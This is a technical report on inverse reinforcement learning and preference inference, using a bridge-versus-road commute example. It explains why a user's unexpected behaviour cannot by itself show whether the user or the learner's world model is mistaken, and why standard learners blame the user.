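# When behavior contradicts a preference learner's prediction: user error or a mistaken model

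## The unexpected action and four ways to explain it

A preference learner is a computer system that infers what a person wants from what the person does. Designers use such systems because almost everyone's actions give evidence of what they care about in a task, and few people can write all of it down in advance. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) counts many kinds of behavior as evidence, such as demonstrating a task, picking the better of two attempts, pushing a robot's arm onto another course, or switching the robot off. Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers the way those people would.

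A learner that has inferred what someone wants can also predict what that person will do next. A mismatch occurs when the person does something else. Mismatches are routine even in a successful system. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a learner that Google trained on about 110 million recorded trips. Worldwide, its top route exactly matched the one the driver took in just under 50% of test trips, compared with 39% for always proposing the fastest route. A prediction may fail because the driver missed a turn, likes the view, or has a wrong idea about the roads, or because the map is wrong.

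### The parts of a preference learner

Most researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations a person can be in, and its actions are what the person can do in them. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes. The reward function gives each state and action a number for how much the person values it. In the Google Maps system, a state is a stretch of road and an action is a turn onto the next stretch. The reward is a negative number that depends on features such as travel time, distance and road surface. The dynamics are trivial because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left.

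Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for good behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function that would explain observed behavior.

The value of an action links the two. It is the immediate reward plus the reward expected afterwards, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because value depends both on what the person cares about and on how the world works.

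People do not always take the action with the highest value, and learners need a rule that leaves room for slips. The standard one is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value(a))

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". To get an actual probability, one divides by the sum of the same expression over all the available actions. With only two actions, a and b, the rule reduces to

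P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (value(a) − value(b)))),

so that only the difference in value counts. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best action, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Many learners never estimate β at all. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the most common form of the model leaves it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. As for why the rule should be exponential, Jeon and colleagues offer a derivation. Suppose a person settles for choices that come, on average, within some margin of the best. The exponential rule is then the distribution that assumes least beyond that fact, and a wider margin gives a smaller β.

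The learner infers a person's reward function from their choices by Bayesian updating. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function. After each action, it multiplies each probability by the chance of that action under the candidate, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must get past a rug. Suppose the person picks the path around the rug, and someone who wants the rug kept clean is four times as likely to make that choice as someone who does not care. The odds that the person wants the rug kept clean, rather than not caring, then rise fourfold. The learner can update the probability of other kinds of hypotheses in the same way, including ones about the person's beliefs or the learner's own map, provided that the designer included them.

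### Three models of one world

Since value depends on dynamics, it matters which of three versions of the dynamics goes into the calculation. The true dynamics, T\*, are how the world works. The person's model, T_H, is how the person believes it works. The learner's model, T_R, is the set of probabilities the learner uses to compute its predictions.

The dynamics a user believes in, T_H, can easily differ from the real dynamics, T\*, so behavior that looks poor under T\* can be close to optimal under T_H. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, mention people who skid on an icy road. Their steering may have been nearly perfect for the road they had in mind.

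Even researchers who distinguish the three models tend to keep two of them separate and treat the third as equal to one of those two. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, list the agent's reward, the agent's belief about the dynamics and the real dynamics as separate unknowns. But Reddy and colleagues point out that the paper's algorithm and experiments assume the agent's belief matches the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues let the belief differ, but they assume the real dynamics are already known or learned separately, and so treat T_R as equal to T\*. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, give the learner and the human expert different dynamics, but they evaluate the learner by how well it does under its own dynamics,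 which cannot reveal that those dynamics are wrong.

Most preference learners separate nothing. They rest on what Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, call the matched-dynamics assumption, the premise that the person and the learner share one correct model of the world:

T_H = T_R = T\*

The equation combines the claims that the person is right about the world and that the learner is too. Shaheen and colleagues remark that researchers often assume both without noticing.

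They also ran an experiment to test whether people's beliefs about the dynamics affect their feedback. The 211 participants helped plan routes for a cartoon elf across a grid, always with the goal of reaching the cookie and avoiding the holes. A randomly chosen half read that the ground was stable and the edges safe, and the rest read that it was slippery and sloped toward the holes. Participants never saw the elf move, so they could not correct these beliefs by watching it. Those who thought the edges were dangerous steered the elf further from them, and the effect was similar whether people compared two routes, corrected one, or stopped the elf and forced a new plan. The part of the effect mediated by perceived risk was 0.59 on the study's standardized scale when the ground looked grassy and 0.33 when it looked icy, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The instructions were blunt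 and nearly all the participants came from one university, so the size of the effect may not carry over to subtler misconceptions, but its existence is hard to dispute. With the goal held fixed, a change in T_H alone changed the feedback that a learner would have treated as evidence of people's values.

The relevant beliefs can also be about the AI agent, not just roads or ice. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) shows that people's preferences also depend on what they think the agent can do, which current methods of collecting preferences ignore.

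### The bridge and the road

The rest of this report uses the example of a person who travels to work and can either cross a bridge, which takes 2 minutes, or follow a road, which takes 6. Each minute lowers the value of the trip by 1, and a bridge collapse lowers it by 100. In the learner's model, the bridge never collapses, so the learner values the bridge at −2 and the road at −6. It predicts that the person will take the bridge, but the person takes the road.

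Four explanations are available. The learner's model puts the chance of collapse at 0% in all of them.

| Explanation | True chance of collapse | Chance in the person's model | Bridge, as the person values it | Road, as the person values it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0% | 0% | −2 | −6 |
| Unusual preference | 0% | 0% | −2 | +4 |
| False belief | 0% | 10% | −12 | −6 |
| Learner error | 10% | 10% | −12 | −6 |

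The first explanation is noise. The person meant to cross the bridge but missed the turn, so a good assistant leaves its model of the person's values unchanged and suggests the bridge again tomorrow. The Google Maps team in effect treated some trips as noise when it removed those that contained loops, had poor GPS or were unusually long. That is a reasonable way to clean a dataset, but it also removes some trips where people took a longer route on purpose.

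If the person has an unusual preference, the road is worth 10 more to them than the assistant predicted, perhaps because they like the view of the river. This raises its value from −6 to +4. Nobody is wrong about the world. The assistant should raise its estimate of the road's value and stop recommending the bridge. It should also try to find out why the road is worth more to this person, because a taste for river views applies to other roads, while a regular errand at the bakery does not.

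In the false-belief case, the person thinks the bridge has a 10% chance of collapse, and so values it at −12, which is −2 for the two-minute trip and −10 for a tenth of the 100 lost in a collapse. The road is the sensible choice given that belief, but it wastes 4 minutes a day. The assistant should correct the belief, ideally with evidence such as an inspection report, and leave the values alone, since this person likes a short trip as much as anyone. A learner that mistook the detour for a preference would keep recommending slow roads. Shaheen and colleagues describe almost this case, in which users avoid a safe shortcut that they wrongly fear and the agent learns that they prefer long paths.

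Finally, the bridge may really have a 10% chance of collapse, and the person may know it. In that case, the learner's model is wrong. Following its advice would double the person's expected cost, from 6 to 12, because of a small daily risk of disaster. The assistant should correct its model and send everyone else by the road too.

Errors of this last kind also happen outside toy examples. Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, in September 2022 after driving off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* (Schoenbaum, 2023) reports on his family's lawsuit, which alleges that Google Maps directed him across the bridge and that several people had told the company about the collapse. The court filing includes a 2020 email in which Google acknowledged one resident's report. If the allegations are true, every local driver who ignored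 the suggested route produced a mismatch by acting correctly.

A map can also show an open road as closed. In September 2026 Google Maps did this with Scotland's A9 and sent traffic down a single-lane road through Perthshire villages, as deCourville (2026) recounts in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*. Drivers who stayed on the A9 against the app's advice had the better model. A machine may also have learned the faulty model itself. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing such models with human judgments, describes a maze-solving agent whose model lets it teleport through walls. A person asked only which path is better may well choose the teleporting one because it reaches the goal sooner, but would immediately reject it if asked whether it could happen.

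The Google Maps paper contains a milder case, from Nottingham. The map data marked a useful road as private property because of a gate, though the gate never closes, and the system attached a high cost to the route. Drivers used it anyway. One version of the learner had a separate adjustable reward for every stretch of road, and it came to fit the drivers' behavior by placing a large positive reward on the gated segment. The recommended route improved. But a fact about the gate had entered the system as a fondness for that piece of road, which is to say that the learner had filed its own error under unusual preference. (The fault lay in the map's data and costs. No probability of an outcome was wrong.)

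More than one explanation can apply at once. With these numbers, the road is the better choice whenever the chance that the bridge collapses exceeds 4%. Suppose the true chance is 3%, the person believes it is 10%, and the learner's model puts it at 0%. Both are wrong, and the person would do better to cross the bridge. If the true chance is 5%, both are still wrong, but the person's exaggerated fear leads them to take the road, which is the better choice. A person can therefore hold a false belief and still choose well, so an assistant that checks only the choice can miss the belief.

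### Mistaken according to which model

The remedies in the last two rows of the table conflict most sharply. Assuring the person that the bridge is safe is right if the person holds a false belief, but it is about the worst thing the assistant could do if the learner is in error.

The person is mistaken if T_H differs from T\*, regardless of the learner's model. But the learner doesn't have T\*, so it can only compare T_H with T_R, its best estimate of the truth. In both the false-belief and learner-error rows, the person's model has 10% and the learner's has 0%, and only the bridge is different. Even a learner with perfect access to the person's beliefs would therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, and it would be wrong in one of them.

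*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge how likely it is that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and lowers the rationality parameter β for choices that look biased so that they count for less. One example is the Linda problem, in which most people rate "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". The language model can safely call this an error, because no fact about Linda could make the majority right. Another example is a doctor who fixes on the asthma in a patient's chart when the evidence points to heart failure. The language model can correctly call that doctor biased only if it is right about the medicine. Some of its scores were systematically backwards, and Horter and colleagues needed outside labels, 20 annotated examples per type of bias, to find and reverse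 them.

Nobody has annotated the bridge. A judge that shared the learner's model would classify the driver who took the road as someone who overestimates a remote danger, and would lower β. If the bridge is unsound, the learner would then give the least weight to the only choice that was evidence of it.

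## Why behavior alone cannot show who is mistaken

Watching the driver for longer would settle part of the question. With β = 1, a driver who prefers the bridge by 4, as in the noise row of the table, takes the road on only 1.8% of mornings, compared with 99.75% for a driver who prefers the road by 6. A single trip by road is about 55 times likelier from the driver who prefers the road, and a week of such trips all but rules out slips. But in each of the other three rows (unusual preference, false belief and learner error), the road comes out ahead by 6, so the driver takes it on the same 99.75% of mornings. Watching for more mornings therefore can't distinguish between these three explanations.

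This is a small case of non-identifiability, in which several explanations predict exactly the same data. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved the far more general result that any reward function is compatible with any behavior.

### Any reward function fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the person's wants into actions. The planner includes every bias and shortcut, and false beliefs too. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π, the rule that picks an action in each situation:

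p(R) = π

The learner observes the policy π and must infer the reward function R. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. This is true because a planner can output π whatever reward function it receives. Whether the driver wants to arrive early, arrive late or drown, some planner leads to the road. The other half of the theorem is that, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

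Three planner-reward pairs fit the driver's behavior but explain it badly. The first combines an indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere, so the driver wants nothing and takes the road regardless. The second combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, so the driver wants only to do exactly what they do. The third reverses both parts, so the driver hates doing exactly what they do, and an anti-greedy planner always picks the most hated action. The same behavior therefore contains no mistakes under the greedy pair and a mistake at every step under the anti-greedy pair.

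A learner that acts on the wrong pair can do great harm. Regret measures this harm as the gap between the best achievable value under a reward function and the value that the learner's policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Everitt and colleagues (2017): for any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions. To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap, D, between its best and worst policies. If the learner's policy falls short of the best by x under that function, it falls short by D − x when every reward's sign is reversed, and at least one of x and D − x must be D/2 or more. A learner with good prior information may do much better on average, but behavior alone cannot rule out this worst case.

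An appendix to the paper gives an example that depends on beliefs. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens could beat her hand, which is unlikely, though Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and so are the two estimates of who will win, so she calls in both cases. One of the two beliefs about Bob's cards is wrong, but her call does not show which explanation is true.

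### Why simplicity does not rescue the learner

The degenerate pairs are simple even though they look contrived, so scientists' usual method of rejecting contrived explanations, which is to prefer simple ones, does not rule them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. If a pair fits the behavior, running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair takes only a few instructions to build from the policy ("ignore the reward and output this"), so all three are close to the minimum. The pair that people would recognize as correct must also specify where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to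 pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to include the size of that effect and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The weakest step in the argument is the conjecture that the correct pair is more complex. If the shortest program that reproduces a person's behavior does so by modeling that person's actual wants and habits of thought, then the correct pair is about as simple as the policy, and a preference for simplicity does not count against it.

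Their result about reversed rewards does not depend on the conjecture. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and its description is only two minus signs longer. A learner that penalizes long programs might favor the correct pair over its reversal by some fixed factor. But both pairs fit everything the person will ever do, so no observation can increase that factor.

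Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalizing running time as well as length does not rule out the indifferent planner, since it takes no longer to run than the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but allows mixtures that treat the person as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

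The result depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes complexity by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some languages the correct pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is enormously long. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding the largest number in a list are short. That seems fair, though they have no proof that a language must be reasonable in this sense. Someone could choose a language because it makes humanlike explanations short, and a learner using it might get good answers. Its knowledge of people would then have come from the choice of language rather than from the behavior.

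### A wrong model of the world can fit perfectly

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so only the reward function and the planner are unknown. The problem is harder for a learner that may also be wrong about the bridge.

Restricting the planner does not remove the problem. Suppose the learner knows that the person is noisily rational with β = 1, which rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. Write r(s,a) for the reward of action a in state s, and T(s'|s,a) for the probability that the action leads to state s'. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The value of an action is then

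Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'),

where the sum runs over possible next states. V(s), the value of being in a state, is log Σ exp(Q(s,a)) over the actions available there, which is a smoothed version of the largest Q. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)).

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that produces a given policy in this setting. Take any policy π that gives each action some chance, any dynamics T, and any function V whatsoever. Then set

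r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s').

Put this into the equation for Q, and the terms containing T cancel:

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s)

Within one state, V(s) is the same for every action, so it has no effect on the choice. That leaves exp(log π(a|s)), which is π(a|s), so the reward function reproduces the behavior exactly. The chosen V also satisfies its own definition, because log Σ exp(Q(s,a)) equals V(s) plus the logarithm of the summed probabilities, which is zero because they sum to 1.

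Cao and colleagues take T to be the known dynamics of the environment, but their algebra does not require T to be correct. T could be the person's model, the learner's model, or a model that is plainly false.

The bridge makes this concrete. Treat reaching work and ending up in the river as the two ways a trip can end, ignore discounting (γ = 1), and give arrival at work a value of 0. The driver takes the road on 99.75% of mornings. The formula then gives the following rewards, depending on the chance of collapse and on how bad a collapse is:

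| Chance of collapse in the model | Value of a collapse | Reward for taking the bridge | Reward for taking the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −100 | −2 | +4 |
| 10% | −100 | −2 | −6 |
| 10% | −200 | +8 | −6 |

(The value of being at home is also free. Raising it by 1 raises both rewards by 1 and changes no choice. The table sets it so that at least one reward equals the trip's cost in minutes.)

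All three rows give the same prediction, 99.75%. If the bridge has a 10% chance of collapse, the top row is what a learner with a wrong model would infer. That learner predicts the driver's behavior perfectly but infers that the driver values the road at 10. The Google Maps learner similarly assigned a large positive reward to the gated road in Nottingham. The bottom row shows that correct dynamics are not enough to identify the driver's preferences either, since it gives the same prediction for a driver who dreads a collapse twice as much but enjoys crossing bridges.

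If a learner can freely choose a reward for every state and action, a wrong model of one environment never causes a poor fit. A learner with fewer free parameters can fit poorly.

The simplest use of the formula sets V to zero everywhere. T then disappears, and the reward is log π(a|s). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences, call this a trivial estimator and note that it fits perfectly. It is a noisy version of the greedy pair. Under this interpretation, the person does things because they like doing them, and their beliefs about the consequences could be anything.

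Rawat and Rust also count the unknowns. With |S| states and |A| actions, the learner needs one discount factor, |S|(|A|−1) rewards (this treats one reward in each state as fixed) and |S|²|A| transition probabilities, a total of

1 + |S|(|A|−1) + |S|²|A|.

Behavior supplies |S|(|A|−1) independent choice probabilities. With two states and two actions, there are 2 observed quantities and 11 unknowns. Only 4 of the 8 transition probabilities are free, because the probabilities of the possible next states must sum to one, so the number of free unknowns is 7. With 100 states and 4 actions, the gap grows to 39,901 free unknowns against 300 observed quantities, and 39,600 of those unknowns describe how the person thinks the world works.

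### What economists assume to get an answer

Economists have studied this problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. They get definite answers by adding assumptions, and with each assumption they take a position on whether the user or the model is right.

The most common assumption is rational expectations, which holds that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, or T_H = T\*. The researcher estimates the dynamics from what happened after people acted, then uses the same estimate for people's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It rules out the false-belief row of the table regardless of the data.

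It also requires a good estimate of T\*, which the person's own choices can make hard to get. If a driver crosses the bridge on 0.25% of mornings, with a 10% chance of collapse each time, the first collapse would come after about 4,000 mornings on average, or eleven years of daily commuting. Until then, a learner that relied on this driver's trips would have no record of a collapse. If it also assumed rational expectations, it would conclude that the driver, too, thinks the bridge is safe and must like the road.

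Another assumption is an anchor action, an option in each state whose reward the researcher claims to know. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which the anchor is giving up on the story, with a reward of zero. Anchors supply exactly the |S| missing numbers, so they determine every other reward if the dynamics and the discount factor are already known. If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the other rewards are wrong too, but the model still fits the behavior perfectly.

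A correct anchor also doesn't protect against a wrong model of the world. Suppose the learner thinks the bridge never collapses. This error distorts whichever reward is not anchored. If the learner anchors the bridge at its true reward of −2, it will infer that the driver enjoys the road (+4). If it anchors the road at its true reward of −6, it will infer that the driver detests the bridge (−12).

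Sometimes researchers can take the whole reward function as known and solve for beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025), whose work Rawat and Rust also describe, did this with professional tennis players by assuming that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They could then infer how servers believed the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning, though they also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. Similarly, if the learner in the bridge example knows that the driver cares only about minutes and collapses, at the rates given there, then a preference of 6 for the road implies that the driver believes the bridge has exactly a 10% risk of collapsing. This approach allows for the person being wrong about the world, but it assumes that the researcher is right about what the person wants. That assumption is easier to defend for a tennis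 professional in a match than for most people in everyday life.

The remaining approach is to watch people in more than one environment. Suppose the city replaces the bridge and everyone knows that the new one is safe. A driver who loves the road will still take it on 99.75% of mornings, while a driver who feared a collapse will now cross the bridge on 98.2% of them. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that when two agents face dynamics that differ enough, their behavior either fits no common reward function or determines one up to an added constant, which affects no choice. Each environment leaves one unknown value per state, and comparing the two gives |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Different discount factors can serve the same purpose. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement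 Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to any number of experts and to dynamics known only approximately, but includes the caveat that real people do not follow the idealized model of choice.

These theorems assume that the person and the researcher are both right about the dynamics in both environments, and that the person's values stay the same. Suppose the learner had always thought the old bridge was safe. Replacing the bridge then changes nothing in the learner's model, but the driver's behavior flips, so no single reward function explains both periods. This is a useful exception to the rule that a wrong model fits perfectly, but it does not show whose model was wrong. The old bridge may have been dangerous, or the driver may have feared it for no reason and trusted the new one. The driver's tastes may also have changed that month. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the learner drops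 noisy rationality and allows any planner, no number of environments is guaranteed to settle the matter.

### Separable in theory, barely separable in practice

Even when assumptions make beliefs and values separable in principle, separating them may require an unrealistic amount of data. Choices depend on the product of an outcome's probability and its value. A driver who puts the chance of a bridge collapsing at 10% and the loss at 100 expects to lose 10 by crossing, as does one who puts them at 5% and 200, or at 20% and 50.

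In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) measured how much this matters using simulated decision makers whose true beliefs and values were known. They made noisily rational choices between options with uncertain consequences, and a statistical model estimated their beliefs, values and degree of rationality from those choices. The model recovered the rationality parameter well, with 90% intervals that contained the true value in 45 of 50 trials, as expected. The intervals for beliefs and values were wide, and the errors in the two were correlated, because a change in one could largely make up for a change in the other. Helzner claims that choices of this kind carry little information for separating beliefs from values, not that separating them is strictly impossible.

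A natural remedy is to add choices between lotteries with stated probabilities. These choices don't depend on the person's beliefs about the world, so they should isolate the person's values. Helzner proves that they do, given sufficiently varied lotteries and unlimited data. But for the same total number of choices, replacing some of the choices with unstated probabilities with lottery choices narrowed the intervals for values by less than 1%. That figure comes from one design with three possible consequences, and more informative lotteries might do better.

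A routine statistical check did not reveal the problem. The check tests, over many simulated datasets, whether each parameter's true value falls within the model's uncertainty intervals as often as it should. The model passed for both beliefs and values, but a model can pass even when its intervals are too wide to be useful. The learner had barely separated what people believe from what they want, yet a designer who ran only this check could think it had succeeded.

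### Behavior follows the person's model, not the world

Even without these difficulties, and with exact information about what the driver wants and believes, the learner could not distinguish the false-belief row of the table from the learner-error row. Algorithms for estimating people's beliefs exist, but they rely on assumptions of their own.

The probability of a choice depends on the person's rewards, the rationality parameter and T_H, but not on T\*. The bridge's actual state can affect the driver's choice only by affecting what the driver believes about it. For the same beliefs, a driver who wrongly fears a sound bridge will act the same way in every situation, including any test the learner might set up, as one who rightly fears an unsound bridge. Bayesian updating on the driver's choices therefore does not change the odds that the bridge is sound.

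Unlike the limits above, this one can't be overcome with better assumptions about rewards, cleverer experiments or more data. These could all improve the learner's estimate of T_H, but T_H is only what someone believes about the bridge, so estimating it more accurately doesn't measure the bridge itself.

A person's beliefs can be evidence about the world if beliefs tend to follow the facts. Suppose local drivers come to fear an unsound bridge 50% of the time and a sound one 5% of the time. One driver's fear then raises the odds that the bridge is unsound tenfold. If the learner initially put the probability that the bridge is unsound at 1 in 1,000, it should now put it at about 1 in 100, which may well justify an inspection. But this inference depends on the 50% and 5% figures, and the learner cannot get either from this driver's choices. It needs other evidence, such as inspection reports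 or a record of how often local fears have proved correct.

The same goes for a driver who learns from experience. If the driver has seen cracks in the bridge, its real condition has helped shape their beliefs, so their later choices provide some evidence about T\*. To use that evidence, the learner has to know what the driver saw and how the driver reasons from it.

### But people recognize each other's mistakes

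The same theorems apply to people, yet people regularly conclude that someone else is confused, misinformed or acting against their own interests, and they often agree in these judgments. It is hard to see how they could agree if behavior really left the question open.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the theorems apply to people too, and reply that observers must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, about what people are likely to want and what roughly rational behavior looks like. They call these normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples so familiar that nobody would think to state them: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and being angry is not pleasant. They argue that a reward function and a planner together contain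 more information than the behavior they produce, so an observer who recovers both must already have had the rest.

This argument is logically sound. It also applies to what people say, since speech is behavior, and the theorem allows for a planner under which "I'm scared of that bridge" has nothing to do with fear. Hardly anyone takes that possibility seriously, but dismissing it is itself a normative assumption, though a modest one. The theorems show that a learner needs some assumptions, but not that it needs many, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few will be enough. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might need only a simple reference to them, where another system would need a long list of rules.

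The reply is weaker as an explanation of people's success, because shared assumptions explain why observers agree, and observers can agree and be wrong. Two neighbors who both think the bridge is sound will both call the driver timid, even if they are wrong about the bridge. Observers also agree less than it may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and a study of a famous puzzle about gambles in which people disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

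Accurate prediction is not much of a check either, because the degenerate pairs predict behavior as well as the correct one. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes attributing desires to people to predict them, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, from attributing desires to satisfy them. Someone can predict a friend's actions very well and still be wrong about what would make that friend's life go better.

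Normative assumptions, which connect what people do with what they want and believe, leave a further gap when the disagreement is about facts. With enough of them, a learner could establish that the driver hates long trips and thinks the bridge is dangerous, but it could not establish the bridge's actual condition. People who confidently say that someone else has a false belief usually have separate access to the facts. A parent who moved the biscuits and knows the child was out of the room can explain why the child is opening the old cupboard, and can open both cupboards to check. A learner with a wrong map has an entry for the bridge but may have no record of what the driver has seen there, and it cannot test the entry by watching the driver avoid the bridge.

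## Why standard learners assign the discrepancy to the person

A learner can revise only what its designer has left uncertain. In most systems that means the reward function, sometimes the rationality parameter β as well, and occasionally the person's beliefs, all of which describe the person. The learner's own dynamics model, T_R, is fixed. A designer could make its entry for the bridge uncertain, but standard designs do not, so when the driver does something unexpected, the learner can improve its predictions only by changing its description of the driver.

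Even learners that model human error assign the discrepancy to the person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for false beliefs and weakness of will. Each of its hypotheses specifies what a person believes, what they value, whether they foresee their own temptations, how steeply they discount the future and how noisily they choose. The learner infers all of this together from a few walks around a small map of restaurants, and every hypothesis assumes that the map is correct.

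A learner's conclusion can reverse depending on which parts of its model are free to vary. In one of their examples, a person goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The learner gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, because it can attribute the donut trips to temptation. Without that option, a learner infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

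### One trip by road

In the bridge example, again with β = 1, the probability of taking the road is 0.018 under noise and 0.9975 under each of the other three explanations. The table compares two learners over one trip by road, one that rules out its own error and one that gives that error a prior probability of 0.05.

| Explanation | Prior, own error ruled out | After one trip | Prior, own error allowed | After one trip |
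|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Unusual preference | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| False belief | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Learner error | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

For the first learner, noise gets 0.90 × 0.018 = 0.016, and unusual preference and false belief each get 0.05 × 0.9975 = 0.050. Dividing by the total, 0.116, gives the probabilities in the table. Learner error gets 0 × 0.9975 = 0 and stays at 0 whatever happens on later trips.

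After ten trips by road in a row, the probability of noise is below one in ten quadrillion for both learners. The first is left with two explanations at one half each, and the second with three at one third each. More such trips never change the ratio between the remaining explanations. If the first learner had started with 0.08 for false belief and 0.02 for unusual preference, its probability of a false belief would be 80% after ten mornings and still 80% after ten thousand, because that figure would come entirely from the designer's choice of starting probabilities.

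Designers rarely write down the zero in the bottom row. It follows from the program using a single model of the world for everything. Under the matched-dynamics assumption, the false-belief row is zero too. A learner that starts with probabilities of 0.95 for noise and 0.05 for an unusual preference moves to 0.26 and 0.74 after one trip. After ten trips, it assigns nearly all the probability to the driver liking the road.

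### A free reward turns the error into a taste

When the learner can adjust the reward freely, it can account for the detour by raising the road's reward from −6 to +4. It then predicts this driver's commute very well, but the same reward can lead to bad recommendations elsewhere. Learners usually attach rewards to features rather than to individual roads, so they can plan in places where they have never observed the person. Suppose this one has attached the extra 10 points to routes without a bridge. In another town, where the bridge is sound and the driver trusts it, the learner will recommend the long way round whenever it adds less than ten minutes to the trip.

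Reddy and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulated grid world. Their artificial user acted almost optimally under an incorrect model of the dynamics. A standard IRL algorithm that was given the real dynamics and assumed the user knew them failed to learn the user's rewards.

Errors in the learner's model of what a person can do can distort the inferred reward in the same way. In an essay on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans consider a learner whose model includes an action the person can't actually take. The learner may infer that the person places a high value on not taking it. For example, a navigation system that shows a locked gate as open would infer that local drivers prefer not to go through it.

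Their other examples concern what the person knows. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed can't infer that they wanted a drink there, so it attributes the walk to some other motive, such as a fondness for walks.

### A free β turns the error into randomness

Now suppose that the learner keeps the values at −2 for the bridge and −6 for the road, and can adjust only β. The predicted chance of the road is

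P(road) = 1 / (1 + exp(4β)),

which is greatest at β = 0, where it equals one half. Every trip by road therefore pushes the estimate of β down, and the best fit is a driver who tosses a coin each morning. That is a poor description of someone who takes the road every day, but the learner has no better one. (Setting β to −1.5 would fit the behavior exactly, by making the driver someone who seeks out the worse route. The standard rule does not allow negative values.)

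At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the driver wants. Bayesian updating then multiplies the probability of every candidate reward function by the same number, so the probabilities stay the same after rescaling and the learner no longer learns from the driver's actions.

The learner loses most of the evidence from a choice well before β reaches zero. At β = 0.1, one trip by road makes an unusual preference only 1.6 times more likely relative to noise, compared with 55 times at β = 1. If the learner uses one β for everything the driver does, a wrong entry about one bridge also weakens the evidence from the driver's choices about fuel stops, parking and motorway tolls.

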